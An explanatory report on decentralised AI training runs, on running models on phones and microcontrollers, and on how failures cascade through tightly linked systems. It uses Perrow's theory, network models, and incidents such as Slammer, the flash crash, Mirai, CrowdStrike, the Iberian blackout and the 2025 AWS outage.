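The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, using DiLoCo at up to 14 sites with a total of 112 Nvidia H100 chips. Nous Research followed in 2025 with Consilience, which it described in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as the largest distributed run so far. The runs of 2026 include Covenant-72B, Avraham and colleagues' Pluralis-8B, and Orion-100B by Cruz's company, Macrocosmos. The table compares them with two central runs. Its figures for computing are roughly 6 × weights × tokens, except for Grok 4's, which is an outside estimate.

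| Model | Where | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Internet | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | Internet | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
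| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Central | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Central | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 5 × 10^26 |

The best of the Internet models, Covenant-72B, used about a thousandth of the computing that went into Grok 4. It scored 67% on a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, against 66% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. This is an achievement for the method, because Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as much text, but Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. Consilience, at the stage Lidin and colleagues tested, scored 24% on the same exam, where random guessing would score 25%.

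Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and only 70 seconds of communication, which is hard to reconcile with the link speeds they give. An update of the size above is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading the other 19 updates at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. Perhaps each participant had several such links. Even with ten minutes of communication, the chips would have been busy two thirds of the time, far more than with the standard method.

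Participation was also not quite open to the public. Each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, and Cruz objects that at 50 dollars an hour almost nobody could join. Pluralis-8B was much more like SETI@home. Its 330 contributing computers, mostly with consumer graphics chips, joined and left throughout a 40-day run, which achieved 63% as much training as a central cluster would with the same computing power. No contributor held the whole model, but the company still ran the service that admitted computers and assigned them their layers.

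Orion-100B has the most weights, but its training run was a two-day test of the system on 48 rented chips in five American data centres. At that pace, training on a trillion tokens would have taken about five years.

### Could they catch up?

The computation used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest centralised runs. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both rates continued, but does not expect them to do so by 2030. A volunteer network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could carry out about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4 but far fewer than the largest runs use today.

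Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better than learning from text, because a thousand machines can each attempt a maths problem without communicating. In 2025, Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by collecting attempts from more than 800 machines and using them to improve an existing model. For its successor, INTELLECT-3, the company went back to a central cluster.

The companies with the most data centres may have the most use for DiLoCo. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by a community over the Internet from training by one company across several distant sites. Only the first reduces the role of large data centres. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), researchers at Google simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year, so that one fails every 13 seconds on average. A single tightly coupled run spent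 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% when the chips were split into 16 groups that did not wait for one another. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible run that draws ten gigawatts across a dozen sites, but expects developers to enlarge single sites first.

### Reasons to run a model nearby

A company can train a model in a data centre and then copy it to any device with enough memory. Running the model at the edge, on or near the device where the data arise, makes most sense for machines that move. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds, and on real networks it often takes 50. A car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer will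 not notice a delay that short.

Devices that do their own computing also keep working in a tunnel, on a plane, or when a central service fails. A recording that never leaves a phone is harder for a company to sell or for the police to demand. The maker saves money too, because the owner pays for the chip and the electricity. The computing may still be less efficient than in a data centre, because a phone serves one person at a time.

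Current phones typically have 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory, which a language model has to share with the phone's other software. A model with 4 billion weights at four bits each takes up 2 gigabytes. If the phone can read 60 gigabytes a second from memory, it can produce at most 30 tokens a second, about five times as fast as people read. Such models can summarise messages, translate speech and draft replies without an internet connection. They store far fewer facts than a model with a trillion weights and are much less reliable at long tasks, so phone makers often send harder requests to a data centre.

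Microcontrollers are limited to narrow jobs. Neural networks of a few tens to a few hundred kilobytes can recognise a spoken command or detect a person in a small picture or a fault in the sound of a motor. Hobbyists have run a language model with 260,000 weights on a cheap microcontroller, and it writes very simple children's stories.

### Trained centrally, run anywhere

Small models have improved quickly. By 2025 the best that fitted on a single gaming graphics card were roughly a year behind the leading models on common benchmarks, though small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in use. More chatbot requests could therefore move to people's own devices. The most demanding work will probably stay in data centres for longer, because an agent that works for hours produces a huge number of tokens and benefits from the strongest model available.

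Better small models do not reduce the need for data centres in training. Developers often improve a small model by training it to match the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. A phone's model may therefore get much of its ability from a model too large to fit on the phone.

The main thing ordinary devices train together is much more modest. Since 2017 Google has trained the word suggestions for its phone keyboard partly on users' phones. A phone that is charging and on Wi-Fi adjusts its copy of the model to what its owner has typed, then sends the changes, but not the text, to a server that averages them with changes from many other phones. Douillard and colleagues developed DiLoCo from this method. An early version of the keyboard model had 1.4 million weights, few enough for a large microcontroller to store. Millions of small devices were learning together from their surroundings,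 as the digital Gaia would have to, but only to guess the next word, and a server in a data centre ran every round of training.

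## How do failures spread through tightly linked computers?

A fault in one computer can now stop services on other continents within minutes. Vinge treated this as a danger even without superhuman intelligence.

### Vinge's warnings

In his 2010 notes on the three stages of embedded hardware, Vinge expected "software stabilized systems" to replace systems that are stable by nature. A tricycle, for example, stands up by itself, but a self-balancing scooter stays upright only while its software keeps correcting its balance. Most physical failures would then start as failures of software, computers or communications, and physical reality would become "as volatile as financial markets". Threats would come from more directions and interact more. Vinge did see a benefit, since a software fault that keeps a plane at the gate may be the mild alternative to a crash.

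Vinge's 2005 USENIX talk included a worse scenario, "The Machines Stop", in which all computers fail. He thought the single point of failure, the part whose loss stops everything, would be semiconductor technology. Nearly identical chips are in almost everything, so an electromagnetic pulse could destroy huge numbers of them at once. He expected software to cause enormous disruptions but not a complete collapse, as long as people used several different programs for the same job.

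He also thought that when a habit brings ever greater rewards along with a catastrophic risk nobody can quantify, people happily ignore the risk. His main example was society's growing dependence on embedded microcontrollers.

### Perrow's two conditions

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow names two conditions that together let small faults grow into large accidents. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. The other is tight coupling, in which parts have so little slack between them that a fault reaches the next part before anyone can step in.

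| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interaction** | Assembly line | Dam |
| **Complex interaction** | University | Nuclear power station |

When a dam breaks, nobody can stop the water, but the cause is usually easy to understand. University departments affect one another in unexpected ways, but there is time to find a substitute for an absent teacher. In a nuclear power station, failures can interact in unexpected ways and also spread too quickly to stop.

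Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things failed, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, not because they are common.

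The two conditions also call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from central managers who can see the whole system, while complex interaction requires people on the spot who can work out what is going wrong. Perrow found no clear way to have both without an expensive redesign.

### The average size of a cascade

Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on:

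expected total = 1 + R + R² + R³ + ... = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 10 failures at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. When R is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, so in a real network the cascade may continue until no parts are left to fail.

The average gives little idea of a typical case. If the number of further failures varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), then at R = 0.9 about 41% of initial failures cause no others, while the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average. Engineers could therefore see years of small, harmless faults in a network that is close to the threshold. At R = 1.5, a cascade in a very large network has a 58% chance of never dying out. The same equation gives the share of nodes in the giant component of a random graph with 1.5 links per node, which is also 58%.

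R can also change during a cascade. If four power lines share a load equally and one fails, each of the others carries a third more, which makes the next failure more likely.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010, modelled two such networks. Each node in one network depends on a partner in the other. The cascade works like this:

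1. Some nodes in network A fail at random, and their partners in network B fail with them.
2. The failures break A into clusters. Only the largest cluster keeps working, so every node outside it fails, along with its partner.
3. These losses break up B, where again only the largest cluster keeps working.
4. The damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

A single random network keeps a giant component as long as its nodes average more than one link each. Two interdependent networks need an average of about 2.46. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose almost 75% of its nodes at random before it falls apart, and its giant component shrinks gradually towards nothing as the nodes are lost. The interdependent pair can lose only about 39%, and the share of nodes still working drops abruptly at that point from 31% to essentially none.

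Buldyrev and colleagues also found that well-connected hubs make a single network more robust against random failures, but give much less protection to networks that depend on each other, because a hub in one network may depend on a node with very few links in the other.

Real networks may not collapse so suddenly. A review with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), says the decline is gradual when only a small share of nodes depend on the other network. The decline is also generally gradual when the two networks have similar connections or when their nodes are linked mainly to nearby nodes, according to *Explosive Phenomena in Complex Networks* (2019).

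How a failure spreads depends heavily on the distance between nodes that rely on each other. Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016), in *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, placed the nodes on grids and limited how far apart such nodes could be. The networks did not collapse when the distances were very short. They collapsed gradually at longer distances and abruptly at still longer ones. Cloud computing creates long-distance dependencies, so a fault in Virginia may stop a door lock in Berlin from responding.

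### Slammer takes ten minutes

Just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm began to copy itself between computers that ran Microsoft's database program SQL Server or a related product. The whole worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into one packet. An infected computer sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of machines infected with Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. But copies of the worm soon began competing for bandwidth, which slowed its spread. It still reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

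Slammer did its harm through the traffic it generated, which saturated connections and crashed network equipment, though it contained no instructions to damage anything. Airlines cancelled flights, and some of Bank of America's cash machines and the terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle stopped working. Many network operators blocked the worm's packets within an hour, long after it had infected almost every machine it could. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) concluded that people could not conceivably respond to an attack this fast, so defences had to be automatic.

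The failure spread through a piece of software that many machines ran. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but at least 75,000 machines did not have it.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, financial markets were more volatile than they needed to be for Vinge's comparison to hold. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, a fund company's program started selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. New York time. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion and tracked an index of 500 large American companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

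High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency programs traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. By then individual shares were also affected, because many firms' programs had stopped trading when prices moved strangely. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for 100,000 dollars. Most prices were back to reasonable levels by 3:00.

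Each program worked as its owner had instructed, and the crash came from how the programs interacted, which makes it one of the clearest examples of Perrow's theory. However, in 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with fake orders, including on the day of the crash.

### Mirai and its descendants

Mirai, a worm that appeared in August 2016, infected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It got in by trying a short list of factory-set user names and passwords, which many owners had never changed. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues later found that it had infected about 65,000 devices after 20 hours and peaked at around 600,000. The infected devices formed botnets, networks whose controllers could order all the devices to send traffic to one target.

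On 21 October 2016, attackers flooded Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Dyn estimated that up to 100,000 devices took part. Computers that got no answer from Dyn automatically resent their requests, so legitimate traffic added to the flood. Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and many other sites became unreachable for hours at a time for many users, although their own servers were working.

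The embedded devices were the weapon, and a central service turned the attack into a widespread failure. The devices' owners probably noticed nothing.

The Aisuru botnet and its offshoot Kimwolf use methods similar to Mirai's but are much larger. The network company Cloudflare estimated that they had one to four million devices, many of them Android television boxes. In late 2025 they directed 31.4 terabits a second at one target, about 50 times as much as Mirai's best-known attack in September 2016. The attack lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's software blocked it automatically.

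### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a small configuration file that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had crashed more than eight million devices, Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported.

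The new file told the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the twenty-first, it looked at a part of memory that it had no business reading, and Windows shut down. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the mismatch got past several safeguards:

- In every test file, the twenty-first field accepted any value, so the software never had to read it.
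- Earlier files of the same type had the same harmless setting and worked well for months.
- The program that checked new files assumed that the software would supply all 21 values.
- The software did not check whether it was reading past the end of its list.

CrowdStrike tested new versions of its software on its own computers, then released them to early adopters and finally to everybody. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to configuration files, which went to everyone at once.

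Many computers could not stay on long enough to download the corrected file, so technicians had to go to each machine and delete the faulty file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. About 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July.

The failure was enormous because the same file reached all the computers. One computer's crash did not cause another's, so R between computers was close to zero. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the formula for cascades does not predict it. The cascade came afterwards, when a cancelled flight left crews and aircraft out of place and delayed other flights.

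### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. It was the first blackout in Europe caused by voltage rising too high, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. If a generator that was absorbing it disconnects, the voltage rises, and another generator may disconnect to avoid damage.

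Spain's grid had little room for such a rise. Its main lines could run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which was close to the level at which generators disconnect. Earlier that day, operators had successfully damped swings in the power flow, but their measures also raised the voltage. Then the generators began to go:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
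| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Operators had shunt reactors that could absorb reactive power, but they had to switch them on by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. An automatic defence did act in time, cutting off customers to reduce demand. This helps when a grid has too little power, but it tends to push the voltage even higher.

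The Iberian blackout cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain, which took 16 hours to restore, and 5,900 megawatts in Portugal, which took 12 hours, according to the trade site Digital Substation. In the rest of Europe, it affected only a small area of France near the border. ENTSO-E's chair told reporters that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

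Embedded processors contributed to the blackout. According to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*, the plants that shut down were mainly solar and wind installations with inverters, electronic devices that convert their output for the grid. ENTSO-E adds that small units such as household solar panels also disconnected. Each inverter's controller measured the voltage and disconnected the plant to protect its equipment, which made conditions on the grid worse for the others. The controllers could affect one another without a data network because power lines connected them.

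Better software might have helped. Many of Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of the voltage. Conventional power stations were supposed to control the voltage, but some absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

### An empty entry at Amazon

The most complicated of these failures began inside a system that engineers had designed for reliability. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from data centres, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. One program draws up lists of the database's current network addresses. Three independent copies of another program install these lists in DNS, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong in Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025:

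1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the list in use, then fell far behind while installing it.
2. A second copy installed a much newer list and started deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old list, which left DNS with no address for the database.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, nothing could open a new connection to the database through its usual address, and the automatic system could not repair the entry. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the outage lasted almost twelve more hours.

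Another AWS system tracks the physical servers and renews a kind of lease with each of them every few minutes. It relies on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to renew a huge number of them at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, and its engineers eventually cleared the queue by limiting new work and restarting machines.

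New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog delayed the settings that would connect them to the network. Automatic health checks classified some working equipment as faulty and took it out of service, which reduced capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., 14 and a half hours after it began.

SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and Amazon's own assistant Alexa+ among the services that failed. heise online's *AWS Outage* also lists the messaging service Signal. Some owners of internet-connected mattresses could not change the temperature of their beds. AWS publishes a summary after each major incident, and in July 2026 its summary of this outage was still the most recent.

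### Did embedded devices carry the failures?

| Event | What carried the failure | Time to spread | Part played by embedded devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Shared database software | 10 minutes | Some lost their connections |
| Flash crash | Trading programs in shared markets | About 15 minutes | None |
| Mirai | Hijacked devices, then a central service | 20 hours for the first 65,000 devices | Carried the attack |
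| CrowdStrike | Shared security software | 78 minutes | Very small |
| Iberian blackout | The power grid | 24 seconds | Controllers disconnected generators |
| AWS | A central service | Immediate, then hours of further faults | Some stopped working |

The table only partly supports the claim that cascading failure is the one danger of a digital Gaia that has come true. Embedded devices spread the failure in Mirai and helped spread it in Spain. In the other cases it spread through ordinary computers, and embedded devices were at most affected by it. Six well-known events are also too few to show how common each kind of failure is.

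Vinge's warning about volatility has held up much better than the comparison with a digital Gaia. He expected physical failures to begin with software faults, and such faults have grounded aircraft and left people unable to adjust their beds. But these systems were tightly linked through central services and shared software, whereas he expected networked objects to deal mostly with their neighbours.

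The results of Di Muro and colleagues suggest that a true digital Gaia would have been less likely to collapse all at once if its objects depended mainly on others nearby. That advantage would disappear if every object ran the same software, since one bad update, like CrowdStrike's, could then reach all of them. Failures can also spread when each device responds only to local conditions, as happened in the Iberian blackout.

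So far, Vinge has also been right that varied software would prevent a complete collapse. Slammer could infect only machines with the vulnerable database software, and CrowdStrike's file did not affect Mac or Linux computers. His fear about semiconductors remains untested. None of these events destroyed chips on a large scale, so people could restart the machines.

### Most faults stay local

Choosing six famous failures makes linked computers look more fragile than they are. Disks, cables and servers break every day in large data centres, and hardly anyone outside notices. Even during the AWS outage, virtual machines that were already running kept working.

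High reliability theorists argue that organisations can run tightly coupled systems safely. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that the people running these systems trained constantly, studied small mistakes carefully, and let whoever noticed a problem act on it, whatever their rank. Airlines, which provide the best statistics, had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, according to their trade association.

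Perrow replies that air traffic control became safer partly because rules on separation and narrow routes gave it more slack, so it is also evidence for loosening the coupling. He also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found that normal accident theory explained them better. Sagan found that groups within the military had put their own interests ahead of safety, and that people often did not learn from accidents. However, Perrow is not a neutral judge of his own theory, and none of Sagan's near misses led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

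Sagan also argues that safety devices and spare parts can do more harm than good, and the AWS outage fits that argument well. Two copies of the program that installed addresses interfered with each other, which could not have happened with only one. But a single copy would have left AWS exposed to ordinary breakdowns, which are far more common, so the outage is a reason to test how backups interact rather than remove them.

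Perrow also points out that an accident becomes a catastrophe only when many conditions coincide. American officials counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as the one at Bhopal, India, in 1984, which killed thousands. In each case, some condition needed for a catastrophe was missing, such as a wind blowing towards a town. Disasters are therefore rare, but their rarity doesn't show that the systems are safe. It was similarly lucky that Slammer carried no destructive code.

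### What reduces the damage

**Circuit breakers** stop activity automatically when something changes too fast. The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence for them, because prices reversed right after it. After the crash, American regulators limited how far the price of a single share can move within minutes. In January 2016, China introduced a cruder rule that closed its share markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the halt, and the authorities suspended it. AWS planned a similar limit on how much capacity automatic health checks can remove at once.

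**Staged updates** go to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected computers and waited, roughly 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike now releases configuration files in stages and lets customers decide when to install them. But these files exist to catch new attacks, so machines in the later stages go without protection for longer. Slammer spread through machines that had not yet received an available correction.

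**Varied software** limits how far a single error can spread, but different programs can still contain the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or teams write separate programs from one specification, then ran a million tests on each. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Using two systems also costs more, because a company has to maintain both, and it helps little if both rely on the same cloud service.

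Manual intervention works for recovery but is usually too slow to stop a fast cascade. People repaired the computers after CrowdStrike's update and eventually restored AWS, but Spain's grid operators could not switch on the reactors that lower voltage within 24 seconds. Automatic voltage control is the obvious remedy there, and ENTSO-E (2026) says its recommendations require only existing technology.

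For the worst case, in which the chips themselves are gone, Vinge proposed encouraging old-fashioned hobbyists who build things without semiconductors. He thought they might save civilization, though he did not expect them to save many lives.
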